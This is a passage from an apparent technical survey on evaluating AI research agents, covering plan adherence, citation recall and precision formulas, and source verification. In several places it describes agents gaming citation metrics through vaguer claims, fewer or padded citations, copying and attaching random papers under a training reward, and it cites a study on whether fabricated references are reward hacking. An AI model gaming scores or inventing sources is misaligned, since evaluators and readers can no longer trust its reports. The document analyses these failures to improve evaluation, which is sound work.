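The agents that revised their plans completed all their planned steps, probably because a plan updated after each observation contains few steps the agent won't take. With Qwen3.6, the version that revised its plans solved the fewest problems. The version with workers had the lowest adherence but solved the most problems with both models. Its plans were also the longest, at about 14 steps for DeepSeek-V4 and 9 for Qwen3.6, so the limit of 24 actions per run may explain part of its low adherence. The adherence figures come from one run per model, while the success rates are averages over three runs. Still, comparing these agents on adherence alone would be misleading.

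A simple remedy is to also report adherence to the original plan. If the agent in the example dropped the reference list in a revision and completed everything else, it would score 4/4 on the revised plan and 4/5 on the original. A reader who saw the difference could then check the revision, where the agent should have given its reason.

### Does following the plan lead to better work?

The best evidence comes from programming agents, not literature reports. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software faults. The plan came from the agent's instructions rather than from the agent itself, and it had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code and validate the patch.

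Liu and colleagues used no LLM judge. Their program assigned each action to a phase, and its labels almost always matched those of two people on a sample of 320 actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). They then calculated three scores:

coverage = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order = planned phases in the right order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occur)

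For the order score, they take the first occurrence of each phase and find the longest sequence that follows the plan. Overall compliance is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). In one of their examples, the agent navigated and patched but skipped reproduction and validation. Coverage and order were both 2/4 and fidelity was 1, so compliance was 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, which is generous for an agent that skipped half its plan.

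The method would also work for literature research, with phases such as search, read, check and write. But it would count any search as the search phase, even one on the wrong subject. The method agrees almost perfectly with people because the question is easier than the one Oota and colleagues asked.

Compliance was higher in successful runs for two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unsuccessful runs were slightly more compliant, though this could also be due to chance (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was also more likely to fail. Any comparison of compliant and non-compliant research reports would have the same problem, because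 the difficulty of the question may affect how closely an agent follows its plan.

Their experiments are more informative than these correlations because they changed the plan but kept the problems the same. All four models solved fewer problems without a plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four, but it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't explain all of the improvement. Incomplete plans were often worse than no plan, partly because DeepSeek-R1 began to produce badly formatted tool calls. This happened on 349 problems when the plan left out reproduction.

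### When an agent should depart from its plan

Each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only without the plan. After Liu and colleagues excluded problems whose results varied between runs, 4 to 16 remained. They inspected these cases and found that the plan had led the models to write faulty tests for reproducing the bug, after which the models kept changing their patches without success. Without the plan, the models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have remembered some solutions from training.

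In literature research, an agent should drop a planned search for recent reviews if the first paper it opens is a thorough review from last month, add a search if two papers contradict each other, and abandon a comparison if the studies turn out to measure different things. In the last case, the reason comes from the agent's own reading. Jia and colleagues excuse departures only when they result from "unforeseen, external factors", which fits a broken website better than a change of mind. Their rule is too narrow for research, where reading is supposed to change what the researcher does next.

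Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to monitor agents rather than as a target to maximise, and their results support this. Rewarding compliance would also encourage agents to write vague plans and revise them often, since those are the easiest ways to raise the score.

It also matters whether a user approved the plan. An agent that wrote a plan only to organise its own work should be free to change it for a good reason. But a user who approved the plan may be relying on a step such as "exclude preprints", so the agent should ask before dropping that step, or at least mention the change in the report. Neither judge's prompt includes this distinction. An evaluator could add it by marking the steps the user approved and separately counting unannounced departures from them.

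### Do the findings reach the report?

An agent can follow its plan and still misreport what it found. In the example, it might note three agreement figures but report only the two highest. *MiroEval* can detect this because it compares the trace and the report in both directions. Its judge, GPT-5.2, first divides the trace into steps such as searching, inspecting evidence and revising a conclusion.

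Across the thirteen agents, the average on text-only tasks was 76.0 out of 100 for findings that reached the report and 50.5 for conclusions with an origin in the trace. The agents differed considerably:

| Agent | Quality of the research process | Findings that reach the report | Conclusions with an origin in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 (MiroMind) | 70.4 | 87.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 72.0 | 83.6 | 59.0 |
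| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 64.8 | 81.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus Deep Research | 70.2 | 59.6 | 39.7 |

The judge rated the research process of Qwen's agent third-best of the thirteen, but a smaller share of its findings reached the report than for any other agent. Checking only the trace would have missed this. Claude's reports included most of its agent's findings, but also many conclusions that the judge could not trace.

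Neither score should be 100. A good report leaves out findings that turned out not to matter, and some of its best conclusions may come from combining findings during writing. The second score is still low enough to be a concern, because readers may assume that everything in a report comes from the research.

A third score measures how well each agent handled sources that contradicted each other. It ranged from 54.2 for ByteDance's Doubao to 86.4 for MiroThinker-H1. This score is relevant to replanning because a contradiction is one of the best reasons to run a search that was not in the plan.

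MiroMind also reports a correlation of 0.88 between an agent's process score and the combined quality and factual accuracy of its reports. This correlation is strong, but it is based on only thirteen agents, three of which are MiroMind's own. Half of the process score comes from these comparisons with the report, so the correlation does not show that a good trace alone predicts a good report.

The exact values depend on the judge. When MiroMind used Gemini as the judge instead, overall scores on the text-only tasks rose by 13 to 17 points, though the ranking stayed the same. In the human study, five experts ranked ten agents on five questions, and their ranking was close to the benchmark's (Kendall's tau of 0.91). This agreement supports the overall ranking, but it doesn't test whether the judge was right about which findings reached the reports.

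### When the provider hides the trace

All of these measures need the trace, and the provider of a commercial agent decides how much of it to show. If the plan is hidden, the evaluator doesn't know how many steps it had. If the plan is visible but the searches and opened pages are not, the evaluator can't check whether the agent followed it. The report is a poor substitute for the trace because an agent can cite a paper without opening it.

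Jia and colleagues could not score plan adherence for their own company's product, Snowflake's data agent, because its trace did not include its planning steps at the time. They also left out the plan-adherence judge for a programming agent that did not write explicit plans. Leaving the score blank was the right decision in both cases, because a zero would have suggested that the agents ignored their plans.

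A partial trace is more likely to mislead, because the evaluator can still calculate a score. If the provider leaves some searches out of the trace, the agent appears to have skipped planned steps, and *MiroEval*'s judge will find the origin of fewer of the report's conclusions. MiroMind acknowledges that its process evaluation relies on agents exposing their intermediate steps. If its own agents had fuller logs than the commercial agents did, part of their lead on these scores could come from the logging.

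Some products show a summary of the agent's work instead of a log of its actions. If a language model wrote that summary afterwards, it may have described the plan as complete when it was not, and readers could check this only against the hidden log. To measure plan adherence, they would need the provider to release each version of the plan with its timestamp, the search queries, the pages opened and any tool errors.

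## Counting supported claims and supporting citations

An evaluator can check a report's citations from the report and its sources, without the agent's trace. Evaluators usually report citation recall, the percentage of claims that are supported by their citations, and citation precision, the percentage of citations that support their claims. Benchmarks use different formulas for both, so the same report can have a recall of 40% under one formula and 65% under another.

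### Where the scores come from

The underlying standard predates research agents. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed that a statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader of the sources P would agree that "According to P, s". The test doesn't measure truth, so a false statement passes if the source contains the same error. The reader must also know what the statement means in context. For example, checking "he was 25 years old" requires knowing who he was and what time the statement refers to.

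Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this standard into two scores. Recall is the share of sentences that their cited pages fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Human judges assessed four search engines that wrote answers with citations, using 1,450 queries. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Both scores are needed because an engine that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but low precision.

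Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the procedure in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the human judges with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Let Cᵢ be the set of sources attached to claim i, and let sᵢ(Cᵢ) be 1 if those sources, read together, support the claim and 0 if they do not or if there are none. For N claims,

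recall = Σᵢ sᵢ(Cᵢ) / N

precision = citations that pass / all citations

A citation passes if the claim's sources together support the claim, and the citation either supports it alone or is needed for the other sources to support it. A second source that repeats the first therefore passes if it supports the claim alone. Gao and colleagues intended this because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

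When sources overlap, the rule can reject every citation for part of a claim. Suppose sources A and C each establish the first half of a claim, and source B establishes the second. A and C both fail because the claim is still supported if only one of them is removed, even though it needs one of the two. The formula of Liu, Zhang and Liang passes all three sources, because it accepts partial support when the sources together are sufficient and none is sufficient alone.

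ALCE's formulas are still in use, for example in *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with text and images. But later work doesn't always keep ALCE's definitions. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues for a "citation precision" that counts only citations whose removal would leave the claim unsupported. This definition penalises extra supporting sources, which ALCE deliberately allows.

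### Turning a report into a list of claims

The evaluator first has to split the report into claims. ALCE treats every sentence as one claim, which is simple but causes problems when a sentence contains several facts. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one source supports a whole sentence and another supports only its second fact. ALCE marks the second source as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for that fact. *ALiiCE* therefore splits sentences into atomic claims, each containing a single fact.

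Splitting sentences into facts also changes recall. Suppose a report has eight sentences and the sources fully support four of them, so recall is 50%. If each of those four contains three facts and each of the others contains one, recall by fact is 12/16, or 75%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the share of sentences that are fully supported and the second measures the share of facts that are supported.

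Most current benchmarks have a language model extract the claims. When Xie and colleagues compared the extracted claims with human annotations for *DR³-Eval*, about 8% of the extracted claims were not in the annotations (precision 0.924), and the model missed 4% of the annotated claims (recall 0.960). These errors are fairly small, but any errors in judging support add to them.

The next decision is which claims need a citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. ALCE requires one for every sentence. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of question answering over long documents, exempts "functional sentences", which are openings, transitions, and sentences that summarize or reason from earlier parts of the answer.

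The exemption for reasoning is risky in a literature report because it can apply to conclusions, which may be what the reader remembers. After describing three studies, an agent might conclude that "automatic checks are therefore reliable enough for medical use". If the judge treats this as reasoning from the earlier text, the sentence needs no source and gets full marks, even if the conclusion doesn't follow.

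The evaluator then has to decide which citations belong to which claim. Most benchmarks use those in the same sentence, but writers often describe a study over several sentences and cite it once. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for writing the related-work sections of papers, also accepts sources cited within a set number of sentences of the claim. This suits normal academic writing better, but it can credit a claim with a source that the agent cited for a different claim.

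After these steps, a judge tests each claim against its sources. Some judges answer only yes or no, while the prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) has five labels: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. With more labels, the evaluator has more choices about how to calculate the score. For example, if eight claims need a citation, sources support three, and the page cited for a fourth does not load, recall is 3/8 (38%) when the fourth counts as a failure and 3/7 (43%) when it is left out. In *CompareDR*, the judge also decides separately whether the claim is true on all the available evidence, and must not accept a bad citation because other sources support the claim.

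### One report under several formulas

Suppose a report has an opening sentence, eight claims that need a citation and a closing summary, each one sentence long. The claims have nine citations between them:

| Claim | Citations | What the sources establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | one each | the whole claim |
| 3 | two | each source establishes the whole claim |
| 4 | two | each source establishes half, and together they establish the whole |
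| 5 | one | part of the claim |
| 6 | two | nothing relevant |
| 7 and 8 | none | |

The sources fully support four of the eight claims, so recall is 50%. With half credit for claim 5, it is 4.5/8, or 56%. ALCE would also expect citations for the opening and the summary, which lowers recall to 4/10, or 40%. *LongCite* gives half credit for partial support and a full point to each functional sentence, and then averages over all ten sentences:

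recall = (4 + 0.5 + 2) / 10 = 65%

The two functional sentences raise the score by nine points although they tell the reader nothing new.

For precision, *LongCite* counts a citation as relevant if it supports at least part of the claim. Seven of the nine citations do, so precision is 78%. ALCE's precision is 6/9, or 67%, because it doesn't count the citation on claim 5. *LongCite* combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 71% for this report.

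ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of computer science questions introduced earlier, is part of a larger set of tests that Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, describe in detail. Its citation scores make up half of the total score, and they treat partial support asymmetrically. Partial support earns nothing in recall, so claim 5 scores 0, but it is enough for precision. Precision is also averaged by claim:

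precision = average over cited claims of (supporting citations / citations on that claim)

Five of the six cited claims score 1 and claim 6 scores 0, so precision is 5/6, or 83%. The asymmetry makes sense because a source that establishes half a claim is worth citing, but the reader still has no evidence for the other half.

The gap between 78% and 83% would be much wider if claim 6 had more irrelevant citations. With ten instead of two, precision over all citations would fall to 7/17, or 41%, while the average by claim would stay at 83%.

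ScholarQA-CS2 also gives half credit when the judge has only a source's title and finds that the title supports the claim. If the system in the example supplied no quotes, its recall would fall from 50% to at most 25% and its precision from 83% to at most 42%. No system without quotes can score above 50% on either. The penalty is reasonable because a title is poor evidence, but it means that two systems' scores may differ because only one supplies quotes, rather than because of the sources they chose. The scoring also doesn't include checking that the papers exist or that the quotes appear in them. Bragg and colleagues therefore discarded the quotes of systems that had no access to real literature.

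Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, use a different unit. Their FACT method extracts pairs of a statement and a web address, merges pairs that give the same fact from the same address, and asks whether each page alone supports its statement. For task t, with Uₜ distinct pairs of which Sₜ pass, and T tasks in total,

citation accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ Sₜ / Uₜ

effective citations = (1/T) Σₜ Sₜ

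A task with no citations gets an accuracy of 0. In the example, only the four citations on claims 1, 2 and 3 pass, so accuracy is 4/9, or 44%. Both citations on claim 4 fail, although the two sources together fully support it. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) objects that this rule undercounts claims that combine several sources, which is much of what a literature review should do. The objection is correct, though it partly defends the paper's own system. Splitting claim 4 into its two halves and attaching one source to each would raise accuracy here to 6/9. *A Tale of Two Graphs* adds that the benchmark's second version replaced FACT with a measure of whether the report contains the relevant facts. The new measure avoids the undercounting but doesn't show whether the citations can be trusted.

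The factual accuracy score of *DR³-Eval* is also the share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim, so it gives the same 44% (4/9) if the judge requires full support from each source. The stricter precision in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures* counts only citations that a claim needs. It also gives 4/9 if claims without full support score zero, but it counts both sources for claim 4 and neither for claim 3, while FACT does the opposite.

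Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, count claims and not citations:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

The example scores 4/6 (67%) on faithfulness. Groundedness is 4/8 (50%) if the opening and summary contain no claims of their own. Dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives the share of claims that have a citation, here 75%. A low groundedness score comes from either bad citations or missing ones, and the two scores together show how much each contributes.

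### Raising the score without improving the report

The example also shows how an agent could raise some of these scores without helping the reader. The table compares the original with three altered versions. In the first, the agent keeps only the citations on claims 1 and 2. In the second, it makes claim 5 so vague that its source fully supports it. In the third, it adds three sources to claim 1 that each support only part of the claim.

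| Score | Original | Fewer citations | Vaguer claim | More sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall over the eight claims | 50% | 25% | 63% | 50% |
| Recall with half credit | 56% | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| Citation faithfulness | 67% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| Precision, partial support counts | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% |
| The same, averaged by claim | 83% | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| ALCE precision | 67% | 100% | 78% | 50% |
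| FACT accuracy | 44% | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| FACT effective citations | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

**Citing less** raises every form of precision, and faithfulness, to 100% if the agent cites only what it is sure of. Recall and groundedness fall, because the claims that lost their citations stay in the denominator. FACT's accuracy leaves uncited claims out of its denominator, so although a report with no citations scores zero, one good citation is enough for 100%. This shows up only in the number of effective citations, so a FACT accuracy figure should never appear without that number.

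Du and colleagues (2025) reported cases of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy, 94.0%, and 9.8 effective citations per task. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had an accuracy of 81.4% and 111.2 effective citations per task. Gemini gave readers eleven times as many supported statements, but also many more bad citations to find. Citing little did not guarantee accuracy, however, since one Perplexity model had 8.4 effective citations per task and an accuracy of only 39.4%.

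Removing a citation can also be an improvement. If the agent removed only the two irrelevant citations on claim 6, precision with partial support would rise from 78% to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. The claim would still lack evidence, but readers would no longer see citations that suggest otherwise.

An agent could raise recall by deleting claims. If the report left out claims 5 to 8, it would score 100% on both recall and precision under all the rules except those that expect a citation for the opening and summary or require each source to be sufficient or indispensable. None of the percentages penalises missing material, so an evaluator also needs to measure whether the report covers what it should.

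A report can raise its score by making its claims vaguer. Suppose claim 5 says that a judge agreed with experts on 88% of claims in medicine, but the source gives 88% for all fields together. Replacing the claim with "judges often agree with experts" makes it fully supported but much less useful. No formula in the table prevents this, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one. Giving half credit to partly supported claims reduces the incentive, since the replacement then raises recall by only half a claim instead of a whole one. But it also rewards a report for claims that are partly unsupported.

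Copying is an even safer way to get support. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first retrieved passage as its answer and cited that passage, and its citation scores were almost perfect. Only ALCE's separate fluency score revealed the problem, because the answer was unnaturally long. A shorter version with just the passage's first two sentences scored poorly on correctness.

**Adding sources.** Recall tests all of a claim's sources together, so adding sources can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one but should not do the reverse. Precision is supposed to discourage adding unnecessary sources. But when partial support counts, adding loosely relevant papers to claim 1 raises precision from 78% to 83%. ALCE's rule works better here because it checks whether claim 1 needs them. Averaging by claim neither rewards nor penalises the agent in this case.

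Sources that repeat the whole claim are harder to deal with. If the three added sources each fully supported claim 1, ALCE precision would rise from 67% to 75%, and FACT's effective citations would rise from 4 to 7, because FACT merges duplicates only when they share a web address. Counting only indispensable citations would prevent both increases, but it would also penalise a writer who cites two independent studies for a disputed result. That drawback seems to outweigh the benefit in scientific writing.

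An agent can also cite longer passages instead of more of them. *LongCite* reports the average length of the cited text so that an agent cannot get a good F1 by citing the whole document after each sentence. In its tests, GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 for a small model the researchers had trained to cite precisely.

More citations do not always bring higher recall. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared its system for writing literature surveys with an earlier system, SurveyForge. SurveyForge had more citations per sentence (0.307 versus 0.287) but lower recall (0.503 versus 0.630). Choosing the right source for each claim evidently mattered more than the number of sources.

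These weaknesses become more serious when developers use the scores in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents partly on a citation reward that averages an F1 score over individual claims. A claim that needs a source gets an F1 of 0 whether it has no source or an irrelevant one. Attaching a random paper to a claim the agent can't support therefore doesn't lower the reward, and raises it whenever the judge wrongly accepts the paper. Precision over the whole report would at least fall with each bad citation. The citation reward also gives full marks to an uncited sentence that needs no source, so transitions and summaries raise the average, as they do in *LongCite*. The other part of the reward, which scores the report against a rubric, has to discourage such padding.

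The safest combination of measures is strict recall, ALCE precision over all citations, and the number of supported claims. To raise its scores with little effort, an agent would then have to write more vaguely, copy, or repeat sources, and a reader could notice the vagueness and the copying.

### Comparing scores

The choice of formula can change how models rank as well as their scores. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's formulas and with its own. GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's formula and 72.3% under the paper's. Among the seven models that received examples in the prompt and then refined their citations, Llama 2 7B ranked first under ALCE's formula and sixth under the paper's, while Llama 3 8B moved from sixth to first. These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because only the formula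 changed.

The names of these metrics are little help in telling what they measure. "Citation coverage" in *DR³-Eval* is the share of required documents that the report cites, whether or not they support anything in it. "Claim coverage" in *DeepScholar-Bench* is a form of recall. Hwang and colleagues list citation recall among the metrics of *DeepResearch Bench*, but neither of the benchmark's FACT scores counts claims that lack a citation.

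The methods also differ in the evidence they give the judging model. ALCE provides 100-word passages, ScholarQA-CS2 provides quotes selected by the system being evaluated, and FACT provides the full text of the web page. The same source can fail when the judge is given a badly chosen quote and pass when it is given the full text. FACT calculates accuracy for each task and then averages across tasks, so a report with two citations affects the final accuracy score as much as a report with a hundred.

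Even with the same formula and judge, scores depend on the questions. Chen and colleagues used three sets of research questions, and the faithfulness of OpenAI's agent ranged from 63.5% on one set to 80.3% on another. A 17-point difference between two agents in different papers might therefore be due entirely to the questions.

Within that benchmark, comparisons are fair. These are the averages over the three sets for the first version of each report:

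| Agent | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness | Implied share of claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 76.4% | 45.9% | 60% |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 74.5% | 61.8% | 83% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 69.1% | 34.6% | 50% |
| DR Tulu, an open-source agent | 69.0% | 52.5% | 76% |

The last column is groundedness divided by faithfulness. This ratio is approximate because both values are averages over many reports. Chen and colleagues last updated their paper in November 2026, but the agents date from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

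OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu have almost the same faithfulness, but DR Tulu's sources supported just over half of all its claims, compared with about a third for OpenAI's agent. Checking only their citations would miss this difference, because OpenAI's agent left roughly half of its claims uncited. LangChain's agent came first on faithfulness but third on groundedness because it also left many claims uncited.

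Groundedness doesn't need to reach 100%, because some uncited claims may be conclusions from earlier paragraphs or facts that any reader in the field knows. But these exceptions would have to be unusually common in the reports of OpenAI's agent to explain the 27-point gap between it and Perplexity's agent.

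## Deciding whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

Every formula for citation recall and precision depends on judging whether a source supports a claim. To judge this, an evaluator has to check whether the source exists, obtain its text, check that it covers the right subject, and then check that it establishes the particular claim.

Claim 5 in the earlier example was that an automatic judge agreed with experts on 88% of claims in medicine, but the 88% in the source was for all fields together. The source exists, its text is available and its subject is right, so the citation fails only the last check. If the evaluator could read only an abstract that mentioned "88% agreement with experts", the citation might well pass.

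### Does the source exist?

An existence check usually looks up the title, authors and year in bibliographic databases and needs a rule for near matches. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a citation to a real paper as real even if the year or journal is wrong. A citation that pairs a real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

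Naboulsi looked up 40,840 citations that language models had written from memory. The lookup was meant to use five databases, but one, Semantic Scholar, was unavailable. It labelled 21.7% of the citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. On 50 pilot citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, the lookup was right only 46% of the time, partly because it can't distinguish an invented paper from a real one that the databases don't cover.

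An LLM judge with web search therefore re-examined every citation that the lookup had not confirmed. This raised accuracy on the 50 citations to 96%, but calling all of them real would have been 88% accurate. A second sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more fabrications, is a better test. After weighting, the combined procedure was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real.

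In this second sample, the judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real. The procedure was right in 48 of the 60 cases where it labelled a citation fabricated. Of the citations that the databases had confirmed, which the judge never saw, only 12 of 20 were correct. A database match therefore seems to be weaker evidence than one might expect, although 20 cases leave a wide margin of uncertainty (39% to 78%). Naboulsi later had the judge re-examine 6,852 database-confirmed citations and reports results with and without the correction.

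Naboulsi assigned all the human labels, so the study could not measure inter-annotator agreement, and its accuracy figures show only agreement with one person. A second annotator might have classified some references differently as careless or invented.

The judge's strictness also changed over time. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations hardly changed. It also did less checking during the second stretch, but the share labelled fabricated stayed at 50% after the amount of checking recovered. When Naboulsi had the judge repeat 500 verdicts with identical prompts, about one in six changed. An evaluator who compares two agents should therefore judge their reports in the same period, preferably in mixed order.

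### Why models invent references

Naboulsi's main question was whether training encourages models to invent references. Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions under four prompts. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other nine had some post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that score well. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third asked about things that do not exist.

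Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the base models. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the post-trained models' rate was 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. After Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in post-trained models was almost the same (35% to 75%), but the fall in base models nearly disappeared because the one new base model also fabricated citations more often when asked for sources.

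On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the fully trained ones. Training did not have its largest effect on these questions, with either twelve models or fifteen, although Naboulsi had predicted that it would because the incentive to invent a source is strongest there.

Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but the models may have just been following the instruction to cite. Base models also had fewer opportunities to fabricate citations. One cited something in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its fully trained version.

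These models could not search, so their rates are weak evidence of how often research agents invent sources. But searching does not remove the problem. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored reports on 72 questions about Chinese law, partly on whether the evaluator could trace each cited statute or case. This existence score averaged 0.86 out of 1 for both GPT-5 without search and Qwen's research agent, and 0.93 for the agent from Deli, a legal technology company.

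### Can the evaluator read the source?

An evaluator can't always open a source that exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) fetch each cited web address and score it 1 if readable content comes back, or 0 if the page is missing, times out, is paywalled or blocks automated visitors. This is a fair measure of whether a reader can follow the link, but it gives a paywalled journal article the same score as an invented address.

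When an evaluator can't read some of the cited sources, the share of citations that support their claims can only be given as a range. If 70 of 100 citations support their claims, 20 do not and 10 lead to paywalled articles, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Reporting both limits would be better than counting the unreadable sources as failures or leaving them out, especially when one agent cites journals and another cites open web pages.

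Naboulsi puts such cases in a separate "unverifiable" category. The judge could not settle 2.7% of the 6,852 citations it re-examined, and in about a quarter of those cases it noted that a site had blocked access. Medical citations were unverifiable more often than academic ones (3.6% compared with 2.2%), so differences between fields partly reflect publishers' access rules.

A web page can also change between the agent's visit and the evaluator's. A support check on the new version may fail a citation that was accurate when the agent wrote it, or pass one that wasn't. Evaluators assessing the agent can avoid this by checking against a saved copy of the text it read. A check meant for readers should use the current page, because that is the version they will see.

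Evaluators often have only part of a source's text. If they have only the abstract, they may reject a good citation because the abstract leaves out the supporting result, or accept a bad one because it leaves out a restriction stated later in the paper. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that checking only the opening of a passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. They move a window across the whole passage and accept support wherever it occurs.

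Quotes chosen by the system under test cause a similar problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 medical questions and required a word-for-word quote from a clinical guideline for each claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, and the share rose to 85.1%. In most of the failures, therefore, the guidelines supported the claim but the model had chosen a poor quote.

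The search also changes the comparison between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78.3% with its own quotes, 41 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but 92.8% after the search, a lead of only 8 points. The first comparison matters to a doctor who will read only the quotes, but the second is a much fairer way to decide which model misreports its sources. ScholarQA-CS2's citation scores also rely on the system's own quotes, so they don't distinguish poor quoting from misreporting.

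### On the right subject, but not enough

Even after obtaining the text, an evaluator can easily mistake a source on the right subject for one that establishes the claim. Onweller and colleagues measured relevance and support separately for reports by 14 models. To assess relevance, an LLM judge compares the claim with the first 5,000 characters of the page. To assess support, which they call factual accuracy, a judge checks the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page and fails the citation if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain. The term "factual accuracy" is slightly misleading, because a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain it.

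These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B, an open model | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

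For the eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to pages on the topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims. A reader who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages therefore learns little about whether the claims are supported.

The exact percentages are less certain. The procedure assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and, like FACT, tests each source alone. It can therefore reject citations that a careful reader would accept. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand while adjusting it, but they report no agreement rate. They say they used 130 queries, yet success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 queries and consistent with 30. The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute values because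 all the models were tested with the same procedure.

The same study varied how much research an agent could do. Raising the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as searches and page visits, had these effects on the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
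| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell by an average of 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Much of GPT-5.4's fall happened between 2 and 10 calls, and the paper doesn't report how many citations each figure is based on. With so few calls, there may have been very few citations (11 out of 14, for example, would give 78.6%).

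*LegalCiteTrust* provides similar evidence but suggests that the kind of search matters. When Li and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus a search tool for statutes, the model's citation trust score rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a search tool for court cases lowered the score to 0.74, even though the reports contained much more legal evidence.

That trust score separates two ways of misusing a real source. Fidelity is whether the report describes the source correctly, and applicability is whether the source justifies the claim it is attached to. Attributing the 88% to medicine alone is a failure of fidelity. If the report gave the figure correctly but cited it as proof that automatic checks are safe for medical use, the citation would be faithful but not applicable. Li and colleagues multiply each citation's scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, so a zero on any of the three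 gives the citation a zero, then average the products over all citations.

### Ways of misrepresenting a real source

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies citations more finely. Its dataset, VeriCite, contains 1,453 citations, of which 504 are correct. The rest fall into nine categories, including a small "other" category. Here is an example of each of the remaining eight. The Twitter example is invented, and the others come from published papers.

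| Kind of error | What the source contains | What the citing paper claims |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | early death and loss to follow-up average 23% | 32% loss to follow-up |
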